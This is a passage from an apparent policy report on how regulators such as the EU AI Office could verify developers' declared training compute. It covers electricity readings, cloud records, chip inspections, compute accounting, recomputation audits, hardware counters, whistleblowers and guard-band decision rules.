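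The AI Office is in a better position because it is part of the Commission, which holds the individual entries. But the secrecy clause alone does not settle whether the Office may use data collected under an energy law to enforce the AI Act.

A rating scheme that the Commission adopted in September 2026 will change this only slightly. If Parliament and Council do not object, each data centre that has reported will get a public label by 15 August 2027, according to InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων* (2026). The label will show power usage effectiveness (PUE), a site's total electricity use divided by that of its IT equipment, but not the total itself. An analyst with a meter reading from elsewhere could use PUE to remove cooling and other overheads from it, but could not convert PUE into FLOP without such a reading.

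### Electricity statistics

National electricity totals depend less on developers than the EU database does, but they are much too coarse to check a single training run. InfoCom cites the International Energy Agency's estimate that EU data centres used 68 TWh in 2024. A training run at the EU threshold uses about 0.01 TWh, or roughly 1/7,000 of that total. A 1% error in the total would equal the electricity used by about 70 such runs.

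The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) surveys electricity utilities about their sales. The utilities divide these sales into broad customer classes, and data centres fall mostly into the commercial class, together with shops, offices and hospitals. A new training cluster may show up as a jump in commercial sales in a rural area with few other large customers, but in a large city nobody could separate it from other growth. Sales figures also leave out electricity that a data centre generates on site with gas turbines.

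Surveying the operators of computing sites directly can be legally difficult. In early 2024 the EIA began a compulsory emergency survey of cryptocurrency miners, whose sites, like AI data centres, use a lot of power. After an industry group and a mining company sued, the agency stopped the survey and agreed to destroy the answers it had received.

### From one site's electricity to FLOP

A reading for a single site is far more useful. Suppose an overseer learns from a grid operator that a data centre drew 100 MW for 100 days, which comes to 240 GWh, and has good reason to think that it contains only H100s. At 1.4 kW per chip, the site can run about 71,400 of them. One hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so at 40% utilisation the chips perform

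71,400 × 8.64 × 10^6 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP

The overseer does not know any of these inputs exactly. If the power per chip could be from 1.2 to 1.6 kW, utilisation from 30% to 50%, and the share of the site used for this run from 50% to 100%, the result lies between 0.8 × 10^26 and 3.6 × 10^26. A declared figure of 0.95 × 10^26, just below the American thresholds, would be within that range.

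Measurements can improve the power figure. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) combines readings from a server with eight H100s at Brookhaven National Laboratory with published benchmark data from clusters of up to 64 such servers. NVIDIA rates the server at 10.2 kW. In the three most demanding language-model runs, it drew an average of 7.67 to 7.79 kW, about three quarters of the rating. That is 0.96 to 0.97 kW per chip, including the server's processors, memory and fans but not building cooling.

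To account for the power the rest of the building uses, the overseer needs the PUE. *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical range of 1.2 to 1.7. At 1.2, each chip needs about 1.16 kW instead of the 1.4 kW assumed so far, so the same 100 MW can power more chips.

| Power per chip | Utilisation | Share of site on the run | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 kW (assumed) | 40% | 100% | 2.4 × 10^26 |
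| 1.6 kW (assumed) | 30% | 50% | 0.8 × 10^26 |
| 1.2 kW (assumed) | 50% | 100% | 3.6 × 10^26 |
| Measured, PUE 1.2 | 40% | 100% | 2.9 × 10^26 |
| Measured, PUE 1.2 | 30% | 50% | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| Measured, PUE 1.2 | 50% | 100% | 3.7 × 10^26 |
| Measured, PUE 1.7 | 30% | 50% | 0.8 × 10^26 |

The measurements raise the central estimate by about a fifth. If the overseer also knows that the PUE is 1.2, the lowest result rises to 1.1 × 10^26, and a declaration of 0.95 × 10^26 starts to look doubtful. But that conclusion is fragile, because the servers in the study do not include separate storage systems or the machines that manage a large cluster. If these add a tenth to the power per chip, the lowest result falls back to 10^26.

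Power per chip also added the least uncertainty of the three unknowns, accounting for a factor of 1.3 in the original range, compared with 1.7 for utilisation and 2 for the share of the site. Better measurements of servers don't reduce the uncertainty in the other two. If the original range contains the truth 95% of the time, it corresponds to a σ of about 0.38 in the earlier model of a check, slightly worse than the reference with which the check missed 63% of breaches.

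The same reading is much stronger evidence when compared with the EU threshold of 10^25, because even the lowest result is eight times that figure. With the central assumptions, a developer that trained a model there for the full 100 days could have stayed below the threshold only by using about 4% of the site or less. There might still be an innocent explanation, for instance that the rest of the data centre was being used to answer users' queries, but the overseer would know to ask about that use.

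An overseer would still need to know utilisation even if it measured power more closely. Newkirk and colleagues built a statistical model that predicts a server's power from the computation in each training step. Its average error was 11.4%, compared with 27% to 37% for methods based on rated power. An overseer would have to use the model in reverse, to infer computation from power, and this works badly because power levels off as computation increases. Two of the study's language-model runs differed 41-fold in operations per server per step, but their average power differed by less than 1%. These figures are per step, not per second, so they don't give utilisation directly. A stress test that trained no model drew 8.4 kW, more than the average of any training run in the study.

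Carbon-accounting formulas have a related problem when used in reverse to estimate compute from energy. Wang and colleagues estimate a model's energy use from its training compute. They scale a chip's power and speed by the same efficiency factor, which cancels out. This in effect assumes that a chip running at 40% of its peak speed uses 40% of its rated power. In the H100 measurements, however, an idle server still drew 1.8 kW, and a busy one drew about 76% of its rated power. If an overseer reversed the formula using the chips' peak speed, and the chips had run at 76% of rated power and 40% of peak speed, the result would overstate the compute by a factor of 1.9. Wang and colleagues also include a separate allowance for restarts and debugging, which would reduce this error.

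All these results are for H100s and 16-bit arithmetic. They would double with an 8-bit format at the same utilisation. Newer chips perform more operations per unit of electricity, so the overseer has to know which generation is in the building before converting electricity use into operations.

### Lists of models and outside estimates

An overseer can also start from the list of general-purpose models with systemic risk that Article 52(6) of the AI Act requires the Commission to publish and keep up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The article does not require the list to include the models' training compute. Most models would be listed because their providers notified the Commission, so the list cannot confirm what those providers declared. It is more useful for finding omissions, because competitors, researchers and employees could notice that a well-known model was absent and tell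 the AI Office.

Such a list can be compared with Epoch AI's Notable Models data set, which Kumar and Manning describe as the most comprehensive public source they know. It includes compute estimates for over 450 models. A model must meet at least one of five criteria to be included, such as more than 1,000 citations, over a million monthly users or a training cost above $1 million. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs several times that amount, so the criteria should not exclude a model near the EU threshold. But Epoch AI must know that the model exists and have some basis for estimating its cost. New models also take some months to appear, so Kumar and Manning left out the 2024 entries when they fitted their forecast.

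Epoch AI estimated that, as of April 2025, about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10^25 FLOP and two exceeded 10^26. If an overseer had received only a dozen notifications of models above 10^25 FLOP, the gap would be worth investigating. It would not prove that anyone had broken the rules, because some developers do not offer their models in the EU, and errors in the estimates can put a model on the wrong side of the threshold.

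Forecasts are much less useful for this purpose. Kumar and Manning expect between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Erben and colleagues, also using Epoch AI's data, projected the number for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Their confidence intervals ran from 25 to 2,007 models, so almost any number of notifications would be consistent with them.

The accuracy of each estimate depends on what the developer has published. If the developer gives the number of parameters and training tokens, or the chips and training time, an analyst can apply the same formulas as the developer. Erben and colleagues give a factor of 2 for the gap between these two methods. That figure allows for some guessed inputs, but it comes from models with enough known details to try both methods.

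Little is known about the training compute of the most advanced models. Erben and colleagues write that it is unusual for developers to report it. They add that among the makers of the new reasoning models, only the Chinese company DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or use of compute. In 2026, frontier developers still publish little, and many outside estimates rest on what they choose to disclose.

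Kumar and Manning take GPT-4o as the largest model released in 2024, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in Epoch AI's data. Meta's total for Llama 3.1 405B is the same. But OpenAI has published neither the number of parameters nor the number of training tokens for GPT-4o, so Epoch AI's figure is much less certain than Meta's, even though both are given to two significant digits.

The best test would be to compare estimates with totals that developers disclosed later. Developers of closed models rarely disclose these totals, so nobody can say with confidence whether estimates for these models tend to be too high or too low. An overseer with the power to demand documentation could run this test by recording Epoch AI's estimate for each model before opening the provider's file, then calculating the typical gap across a few dozen models. This would show how closely the estimates match declarations, but it would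 measure their accuracy only for runs that the overseer had verified in some other way.

Information is patchy even for open models, whose weights anyone can download. Wang and colleagues studied 5,227 popular models on the Hugging Face platform, where developers can fill in a field for their training emissions. Fewer than 0.2% of the platform's entries had it filled in. The researchers sorted the models into three groups by how much their developers disclosed, and used the best-documented group to fill gaps in the others. They put the uncertainty of their total at ±40%. The error for a single model can easily be larger, because some errors cancel out in a sum over thousands of models.

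Estimates of computing clusters have similar gaps. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected public information on about 500 systems, which they estimate cover only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance as of March 2025. A developer's cluster being missing from the data set is therefore almost no evidence that it doesn't exist.

A cluster listed in the available data sets can provide a useful upper limit on a developer's training compute. Erben and colleagues mention xAI's site in Memphis, which in July 2024 became the first to reach 100,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, that many chips perform about 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. A declaration far above this amount for a run of that length would imply that the developer used another cluster as well. But a developer that wants to avoid a threshold understates its compute, and an upper limit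 can't reveal this because the chips may have been doing something else. The chip counts in such data sets also often come from a company's own announcements.

The aggregate sources may show that a run was possible but rarely that a declaration is false. A single site's meter reading comes closest to showing a declaration is false, provided someone other than the developer can say how much of the site the run used.

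| Source | Origin of the figures | Coverage or error | Question it can help answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customs and export data | Exporters and importers | Broad tariff codes; no record of later use | Could a country have enough chips for such a run? |
| Estimates of smuggled chips | Outside researchers | From 10,000 to several hundred thousand for China in 2024 | Can low official imports rule out a run? |
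| EU data-centre database | Data-centre operators, sometimes the developer itself | 35% of sites reported; 76.8% of these judged reliable | Which sites have enough power? |
| National electricity statistics | Utilities and statistical agencies | A 1% error in the EU total equals about 69 runs at 10^25 FLOP | Is data-centre demand growing in a region? |
| One site's electricity, converted into FLOP | Grid operator, plus assumptions about the site's use | About a factor of 2 either way | Could this site have performed the run, and is a very low declaration plausible? |
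| Article 52(6) list | Mostly providers' notifications | Models, not compute totals | Is a well-known model missing? |
| Epoch AI's model estimates | Outside analysts, often using developers' statements | Up to a factor of 2 between methods for documented models; unknown for closed ones | Which models deserve a closer look? |
| Data set of Pilz and colleagues | Public reports and company announcements | 10% to 20% of world performance | Does a developer have a known cluster large enough for the run? |

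## Evidence that the developer does not control

To use a site's meter reading to check one training run, the overseer needs a source other than the developer for what the chips were doing. That source might be a cloud company, an inspector, a device attached to the chips or an employee. The overseer still has to trust whichever source it uses.

### Cloud records

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which keep detailed records for their own purposes. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), written while Executive Order 14110 was still in force, Heim, Fist and colleagues proposed using these records to check what developers report. They used interviews and published privacy policies to work out which data cloud companies hold and how easily a customer could distort that data.

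| Type of data | Examples | Do cloud companies collect it? | Could a customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly, if at all |
| Whole cluster | Power use, traffic between servers | Yes | To some extent, probably by slowing down the work |
| Individual servers | Activity of chips and memory | Some do | To some extent, probably by slowing down the work |
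| Content | Code, training data, settings | No | Not applicable |

Billing records supply two of the four quantities in the hardware-based formula, the number of chips and the time. The overseer can combine these with the chips' peak speed and an assumed utilisation to calculate an upper limit on the compute of any single job the customer ran with that provider. Heim and colleagues estimate that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34% utilisation, to reach 10^26 operations. But the formula gives 1.6 × 10^26 for those inputs, so about 38,000 chips would be enough. An overseer that questioned only customers with 60,000 chips or more would overlook some that could pass 10^26 operations.

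A bill does not show what the customer did with the chips. The same 38,000 chips could train one large model or ten small ones, or answer users' queries. The cloud company can narrow down the use from the pattern of activity, because large training runs tend to keep tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular traffic between them and little to the outside. Researchers have trained classifiers on data from more than 3,000 jobs that told AI jobs apart across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. However, they had run most of the jobs themselves, on a few hardware configurations. Ansari adds that nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against customers who disguise their work. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

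Each cloud company also sees only its own machines. If a developer splits a model's training between two companies, both sets of records can be accurate without either showing a total above the threshold. Heim and colleagues therefore want cloud companies to estimate the rate of computation as well as the total. They could then identify a customer whose rate would exceed the threshold over a normal training period, even if the customer left before reaching it.

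Cloud records are not independent evidence when the developer and the cloud company are the same firm, as at Google, or have close financial ties. When Heim and colleagues wrote, OpenAI had such ties with Microsoft, and Anthropic had them with Amazon. Heim and colleagues see "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" in both kinds of case. They recommend extra outside scrutiny, a whistleblower scheme and rules that keep the two businesses sufficiently separate. Cloud records are therefore least useful for some of the largest developers, and better suited to checking a smaller developer that rents from an unrelated company and trains a model close to the EU threshold.

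The overseer also has to get the records directly from the cloud company, because a developer could alter a bill before forwarding it. The AI Office's requests under Article 91 go to the provider of the model, so Article 91 alone does not let it request records from the cloud company.

### Inspections and chip counts

If the developer owns its data centre, an inspector can count the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a simple version in which inspectors visit, count the chips, and install cameras to make sure they stay in place. This requires no new technology, and Ansari also rates inspection as ready to use. But it requires physical access, which Articles 91 and 92 do not explicitly give the AI Office.

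A chip count, like a bill, gives an upper limit on training compute. Over 90 days at 50% utilisation, 2,000 H100s training in a 16-bit format can perform about 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so a site with that many chips could not have passed the EU threshold alone in that time. With 10,000 H100s the limit is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which rules out a run above the American threshold but not one above the EU threshold.

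Inspectors can count chips only at the sites they know about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements, seven of which include on-site inspectors. They argue that as the compute needed for a violation falls, finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to become unworkable. In the Epoch AI data they cite, 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips can be traced to an owner. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are attributed to China and 3.4 million to a mix of small companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI had located the buildings that house 15% of the chips, though it had searched only for large sites.

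According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 MW but may miss smaller ones. A 100-day training run at the EU threshold needs only about 4 MW, so it could take place at a site small enough for satellites to miss.

### Compute accounting

Compute accounting starts from the upper limit and subtracts every use of the chips that the overseer has verified. It resembles material accountancy for plutonium, except that the quantity is chip-hours. If the remainder is too small for a training run above the threshold, the site cannot have hosted a hidden one. (Heim and colleagues use the term more loosely, for any estimate of the compute a customer used on a cluster.)

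Suppose inspectors have counted 10,000 H100s at a site and watched them for 90 days, which makes 21.6 million chip-hours.

| Use | Evidence | Chip-hours (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Total available | Chip count and cameras | 21.6 |
| Declared training run | Recomputed samples | −6.0 |
| Answering users' queries | Recomputed samples | −8.0 |
| Small experiments | Recomputed samples | −3.0 |
| Idle or under repair | Power readings | −1.6 |
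| Unexplained | | 3.0 |

At 50% utilisation in a 16-bit format, an H100 performs about 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP an hour. The unexplained hours could therefore have produced at most about 0.53 × 10^25 FLOP, which is too little for a separate run above the EU threshold.

That conclusion depends on the number format and on how many of the users' queries the overseer can verify. The chips are twice as fast in an 8-bit format, so the same 3 million hours would be enough for 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP. The overseer therefore has to assume the fastest format the chips support, unless it can rule that format out. If it could confirm only 5 million of the 8 million hours attributed to queries, the unexplained total would double to 6 million, and even a hidden 16-bit run could exceed the threshold.

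Even the original 3 million hours could matter if the developer used them to train the declared model further. At 40% utilisation, the declared run accounts for 0.85 × 10^25 FLOP. Adding the unexplained 0.53 × 10^25 would bring the model's total to 1.39 × 10^25 FLOP.

A developer could also claim more hours for a run than it needed. If the declared run had achieved 50% utilisation instead of 40%, it would have taken 4.8 million hours, and the developer could have used the other 1.2 million for something else without leaving any hours unexplained. To notice this, the overseer has to know how efficiently that kind of run should perform on that cluster. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists this as an open research problem, along with predicting how much power such a run should draw.

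### Recomputing parts of a training run

The largest deductions in the example depend on recomputation, in which an inspector repeats a small part of the declared work and compares the results. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed such a system for large training runs.

In Shavit's design, firmware (software built into the chip) interrupts the chip at random moments and copies the part of the model held in the chip's memory. The firmware computes a hash of this copy, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the copy changes, and stores the hash where only the firmware can write. Later, an inspector selects chips at random, reads their hashes and asks the developer for the matching training records. These records contain the training data in order, the settings and checkpoints, which are complete copies of the model at intermediate stages.

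The inspector then picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training between them and compares the result with the later checkpoint. If the record passes these tests and matches the fingerprint on the chip, the inspector can use the record to calculate the run's compute.

The number of chips to inspect follows from ordinary sampling theory. If each randomly chosen chip has a probability q of holding a fingerprint from the illegal run, the number needed to find at least one with probability p is

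s = log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

Shavit gives the example of a year-long run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP that occupies 314 H100s working at full speed. If the developer owns 100,000 chips, a random chip has a 0.31% chance of having taken part. A chip that saves a copy every ten days on average has a 95% chance of holding at least one from the past 30 days, so q, the chance that a random chip holds a copy from the run, is about 0.3%. The inspectors need to check 771 chips over the year for a 90% chance of catching the run.

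A developer with 1,000 chips would face only seven inspections a year. Larger runs are easier to catch. For a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP, inspecting 60 of the 100,000 chips would be enough.

Shavit also estimated how many inspectors it would take to monitor the world for training runs of about 10^25 FLOP. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, compared with the IAEA's 280 active inspectors in 2021. With the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count, and the other assumptions unchanged, it would take about 470 inspectors.

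These figures guarantee detection only for runs of at least twice the legal limit. A copy saved before the run reaches the limit is not evidence of a violation, because the developer might have stopped there. With a limit of 10^25 FLOP, the guarantee therefore does not cover the run of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in the earlier example of a false declaration. Shavit proposes halving the limit used in the calculation, which roughly doubles the number of inspections.

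The overseer still has to trust the firmware, and therefore the chipmaker, as well as the register of who owns which chips. The overseer also needs what Shavit calls a trusted cluster. This is a small set of chips, cut off from outside networks, on which both sides are willing to repeat the training. Without this cluster, the developer would have to hand its data and model to the inspector.

The main unsolved problem is showing that a training record is the original and not one the developer constructed afterwards. Researchers have already defeated early tests for this. Many chips already in use also lack the necessary security features.

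### ReplayAudit

*REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) tested a related method on real but much smaller training runs. In its setting, a customer pays a company to fine-tune a language model and wants to know whether the company followed the agreed procedure. The company uses LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged.

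At every training step, the company records the loss (a measure of the model's error), the size of the change to the parameters and a fingerprint of the complete training state. It also stores a full checkpoint every few steps. At the end, it seals the records so that any later change would be visible. The auditor chooses which steps to check only after the records are sealed. For each chosen step, the auditor loads the nearest earlier checkpoint, repeats the training up to that step and compares the result with the record.

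The main demonstration used a model with 7 billion parameters, trained for 100 steps with a checkpoint every five. Xia and colleagues planted a false loss at step 19, a false parameter change at step 35 and a skipped update at step 51. The auditor drew ten steps at random. The first seven passed, and the eighth was step 35. The record listed the size of the parameter change as zero, but recomputing it gave 0.085, so the auditor rejected the record and stopped. Separate, targeted checks of steps 19 and 51 caught the other two falsifications, and an honest run passed.

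Training took 363 seconds and the audit about 145, or 40% as long, even though it stopped early. The proportion could be much lower for a long run, because the number of checks needed depends mainly on what fraction of the steps is false. If only a few steps are false, however, random checks are likely to miss them. When an auditor draws ten steps out of 200, the chance of picking a false one is 5% if there is one, 23% if there are five and 41% if there are ten. (The chance of detection is somewhat higher, because the auditor also repeats the steps between the checkpoint and the chosen step.)

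Xia and colleagues tried to improve these odds by using most of the checks on the 15% of steps with the most unusual reported figures. They measured the effect on a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for 100 steps.

| Falsification | Random checks needed | Guided checks needed | Change in median audit time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong learning rate at 5 steps | 37 | 12 | −49% |
| Wrong learning rate at 10 steps | 20 | 6 | −67% |
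| 5 skipped updates | 37 | 46 | +38% |

The numbers of checks give at least a 90% chance of picking a false step. Guidance helped when the company had changed the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters, because many of those steps looked unusual. None of the skipped updates looked unusual, so the auditor wasted most of the guided checks. Xia and colleagues also set the numbers using the locations of the false steps, which a real auditor would not know.

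Shavit expected small hardware differences to make repeated training drift slightly, so an inspector would have to accept small mismatches, which a cheater might use to hide changes. Xia and colleagues got a more encouraging result by forcing the chips to calculate in a fixed, repeatable way. All 2,100 steps they repeated, on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, matched exactly. The auditor needed the same type of chip and the same software as the original run.

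This exactness slowed the training of the 7-billion-parameter model by 13% to 50%, depending on the length of the texts, while the recording itself added less than 1% overhead. Shavit had warned that developers would accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%. Xia and colleagues also did not test pre-training on thousands of connected chips, which accounts for most of the compute used for a large model.

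ReplayAudit addresses a customer's worry that the company did less work than it claims, whereas an overseer of compute thresholds worries that the developer did more. Xia and colleagues state that passing the audit does not establish how much compute the company used. A developer could present a perfect record of one stage of training and leave out what came before or after it.

Shavit suggests requiring every run to start from random values that an inspector can reproduce, which would reveal earlier training. To detect later training, the overseer could compare the last checkpoint with the released model. Neither check would reveal a separate run on other chips, so the overseer would still need compute accounting.

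### Counters and signed records

Recomputation would matter less if chips reliably counted their own operations. Ansari reports that the H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory use, power and traffic with other chips. Chip designers included them to help find faults and improve performance, and software on the host server reads them.

Such automatic readings are called telemetry. In a developer's own data centre, the developer runs the software that collects them, and an overseer who receives a file of readings cannot tell from the file whether the software changed or omitted any. The readings are therefore no more independent than the developer's own calculation, although they are harder to invent consistently for thousands of chips. Readings from a rented cluster are more independent if the cloud company collects them from the counters through software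 that the customer cannot alter.

A cryptographic signature could remove the dependence on this software. The device that counts the operations holds a secret key and uses it to sign each reading. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the reading came from that device and has not been changed. The overseer must still trust whoever designed and built the device, but not the people who store or send the readings.

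The most developed proposal of this kind is Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees, or FlexHEG. As Ansari describes it, an additional processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, inside an enclosure designed to resist tampering. This processor monitors every instruction and all the data that pass in or out, counts each operation only once, and issues authenticated records of the count. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the processor erases its secret keys and may permanently disable the chip. With the records from every chip in a cluster, an overseer could add up the operations without seeing the model or its training data.

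According to one of Ansari's sources, nobody has yet demonstrated working on-chip metering. Another source estimates that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that widespread use would take four more years because new chips have to replace old ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, however, estimates that engineers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in less than two years and add it to existing chips.

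*Verifying International Agreements on AI* also describes devices that operate outside the chip. Network taps would copy the data that chips exchange, so an analyst could compare them with the declared work. Sensors could measure power and other physical signals without relying on the chip's own counters. Some versions could be fitted to existing equipment, but researchers have yet to build or test many of the components.

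Even a perfect counter would not give the legally relevant figure, because it would include recomputed activations and other operations that the EU's counting rules exclude. The overseer would also have to assign operations to a particular model. Without that step, a signed count is another upper limit, though much tighter than the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed.

### Whistleblowers and interviews

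Employees can provide information that doesn't depend on a list of chips or data centres. Someone who worked on an undeclared run may know where it took place, how long it lasted and which team paid for it. They can report this directly to the AI Office through its whistleblower tool. The Office could learn from even a brief report which cluster logs or bills to request.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to implement, but says their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. If 50 people know about an undeclared run and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 64%. With ten people, it falls to 18%. These percentages are illustrative, and employees' decisions are not fully independent, since they may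 all fear the same retaliation or accept the same explanation from their manager.

Interviews may help when employees do not come forward. An overseer can question several people separately about the same run and compare their answers, though this works only if some of them tell the truth or lie badly. Employees can also make honest mistakes in reports or interviews. For example, an engineer may see a large job on a cluster without knowing whether it produced a new model or continued training one that the developer had already declared.

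### Several layers of evidence

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes combining six "largely independent" layers of verification: security features on chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. It argues that each layer could verify compliance by itself if fully implemented, and that together they would compensate for one another's weaknesses.

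How much the layers add depends on whether they fail for the same reasons, as with the correlated references discussed earlier. If three methods each independently miss half of all violations at known sites, together they miss one in eight of them. But if all three rely on the same list of chips, and one violation in five occurs at a site whose chips are not on the list, they all miss those violations too, and the combined miss rate is 30%.

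Adding a fourth method that uses the same list would reduce the rate only to 25%. Adding a whistleblower programme instead, with a 50% chance of exposing a violation at any site, would reduce it to 15%, even though the programme is no more accurate than the other methods.

Chipmakers could be another common point of failure, because firmware that saves copies of a model, counters on the chip and signed records may all depend on the same manufacturer. Two layers can use different techniques and still not be independent, so an overseer has to check whether any single false input or faulty component could mislead both.

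### Which methods are ready

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms by how close they are to practical use. The table combines those ratings with the evidence above.

| Evidence | What the overseer still has to trust | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud records | The cloud company, and its independence from the developer | Ready to use |
| Inspections and chip counts | The inspectors and the list of sites | Ready to use, given legal access |
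| Compute accounting | The evidence for every deduction | Simple in principle, but verifying each use needs research |
| Recomputed training records | The stored records, the chip register and the trusted cluster | Small-scale tests only |
| Unsigned chip counters | Whoever runs the software that reads them | Available, but easy for an operator to misreport |
| Signed hardware records | The designers and manufacturers of the device | Needs research and development |
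| Whistleblowers | The person's honesty and knowledge | Ready to use |

Ansari concludes that the mechanisms most needed to verify a treaty, including on-chip metering and proof of training, are the least mature. However, *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, finds that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology, and some with existing hardware.

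The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they give most weight to different agreements. The agreements that Harack and colleagues consider verifiable today mainly involve sharing knowledge, supplying chips or pooling resources. They consider rules on what data centres compute, including training thresholds, unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. Ansari would agree that these rules cannot be verified today.

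They differ more on how quickly this could change. Harack and colleagues propose installing special-purpose verification devices in data centres and building one data centre, checked by all sides, for sensitive comparisons. This would avoid the wait for new chips to replace old ones, which accounts for at least half of the longer timetable that Ansari cites. Installing and securing the devices across many sites would still be a large project. Harack and colleagues assume that even small data centres would need them, because developers may learn to spread training over many locations. Ansari adds that governments may have limited time to require such hardware, because the requirement is practical only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips.

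Most of this research assumes that one powerful state is checking another. The AI Office has an easier task in one respect, because it has legal authority over the companies it checks. Ansari argues that protection against commercial cheating need not be perfect as long as evasion costs more than compliance, and suggests that domestic regulators could use adapted versions of existing counters when operators cooperate. An uncooperative operator that runs its own data centre is harder to check. Until signed counters or outside devices are available, the overseer would have to rely mainly on inspections, employees and whatever parts of the training it can have recomputed.

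## Audit rules and thresholds that allow for bad reference data

Until its evidence improves, an overseer must still decide how to treat declared figures it cannot confirm. Its rules also affect whom the remaining errors harm. Honest developers may face extra work and unjustified suspicion, or the public may lose the protection that the legal duties were meant to provide.

### Guard bands

Laboratories that test products against a limit have the same problem when their instruments are imprecise. Before testing, they adopt a decision rule, which MHForce's *Decision Rule Guidance* (2024) defines as a rule for accounting for measurement uncertainty when stating whether something meets a requirement. The tolerance limit, which here is the legal threshold, does not change. The laboratory compares its measurement with a separate acceptance limit, and the gap between the two limits is called the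 guard band.

The OIML guide on testing products against a limit covers three such rules. An overseer could apply them to its own estimate of a model's training compute, whatever the developer declared. With the baseline reference from the earlier model (σ of 0.35, no bias) and the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, they work as follows:

- Under simple acceptance, the overseer treats a model as above the threshold if its estimate is above 10^25.
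- Under guarded acceptance, it treats a model as below the threshold only if its estimate is below 0.56 × 10^25. A model exactly at the threshold would then pass 5% of the time.
- Under guarded rejection, it treats a model as above the threshold only if its estimate exceeds 1.78 × 10^25. A model exactly at the threshold would then fail 5% of the time.

The table gives the chance that the overseer treats a model as above the threshold.

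| True compute (10^25 FLOP) | Guarded rejection | Simple acceptance | Guarded acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | almost none | almost none | 4% |
| 0.5 | almost none | 2% | 37% |
| 0.8 | 1% | 26% | 84% |
| 1.5 | 31% | 88% | over 99% |

Guarded rejection protects honest developers but lets 69% of models trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP go undetected. Guarded acceptance catches nearly all of those models, but it also wrongly flags most models at 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which are lawfully below the threshold. It is less sensitive to bias in the reference than simple acceptance. If the reference is 30% too low, the chance of catching a model at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP falls from 88% to 56% under simple acceptance, but only to 96% under guarded acceptance. A guard band doesn't help if the estimate comes from the developer's false figure.

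An overseer can set the acceptance limit to give a desired probability that a single item conforms, or an acceptable level of confidence on average over many items. ISO/IEC's edition of the same guide (2012) treats these as separate problems. Using an average suits a factory that makes thousands of parts, but an overseer of a few dozen AI models, each with its own owner and risks, would do better to set the acceptable risk for each model.

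An overseer can also apply a guard band to the declared figure. The Commission lets providers report estimates that are accurate to within 30%, so the true total can exceed the threshold of 10^25 FLOP whenever the declared figure is above 0.77 × 10^25. If the overseer examined every declaration between those two figures, the guard band would be 0.23 × 10^25 FLOP wide and would include some honest developers, such as the one in the earlier example that used publicly accessible synthetic data and correctly declared 0.84 × 10^25.

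There may not be many models inside the guard band. In the data that Kumar and Manning used, models ten times larger together receive roughly ten times as much compute, which implies about the same number of models at each order of magnitude. Their median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest. If models are about as common near the EU threshold, one or two a year would fall inside the guard band. The real number is probably higher, because the data set leaves out many smaller models.

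A dishonest developer can avoid the guard band by declaring less, but a larger lie is easier to catch. A developer that used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP would have to declare 0.76 × 10^25 instead of 0.95 × 10^25, which would raise the chance that the baseline check catches it from 37% to 62%. For a developer that used 1.1 × 10^25, the chance would rise from 11% to 28%. These increases disappear if the developer can look up the reference figure before it declares.

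In the EU, an overseer could use this guard band only to decide whom to question, because the threshold in the AI Act remains 10^25. The honest developer at 0.84 × 10^25 would have to answer a request for documents but not take on the duties for models with systemic risk. If lawmakers lowered the threshold to 0.77 × 10^25, that developer would take on those duties. The same 30% margin would then make declarations down to 0.59 × 10^25 uncertain, so the overseer would need a new guard band.

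### Missing records and the burden of proof

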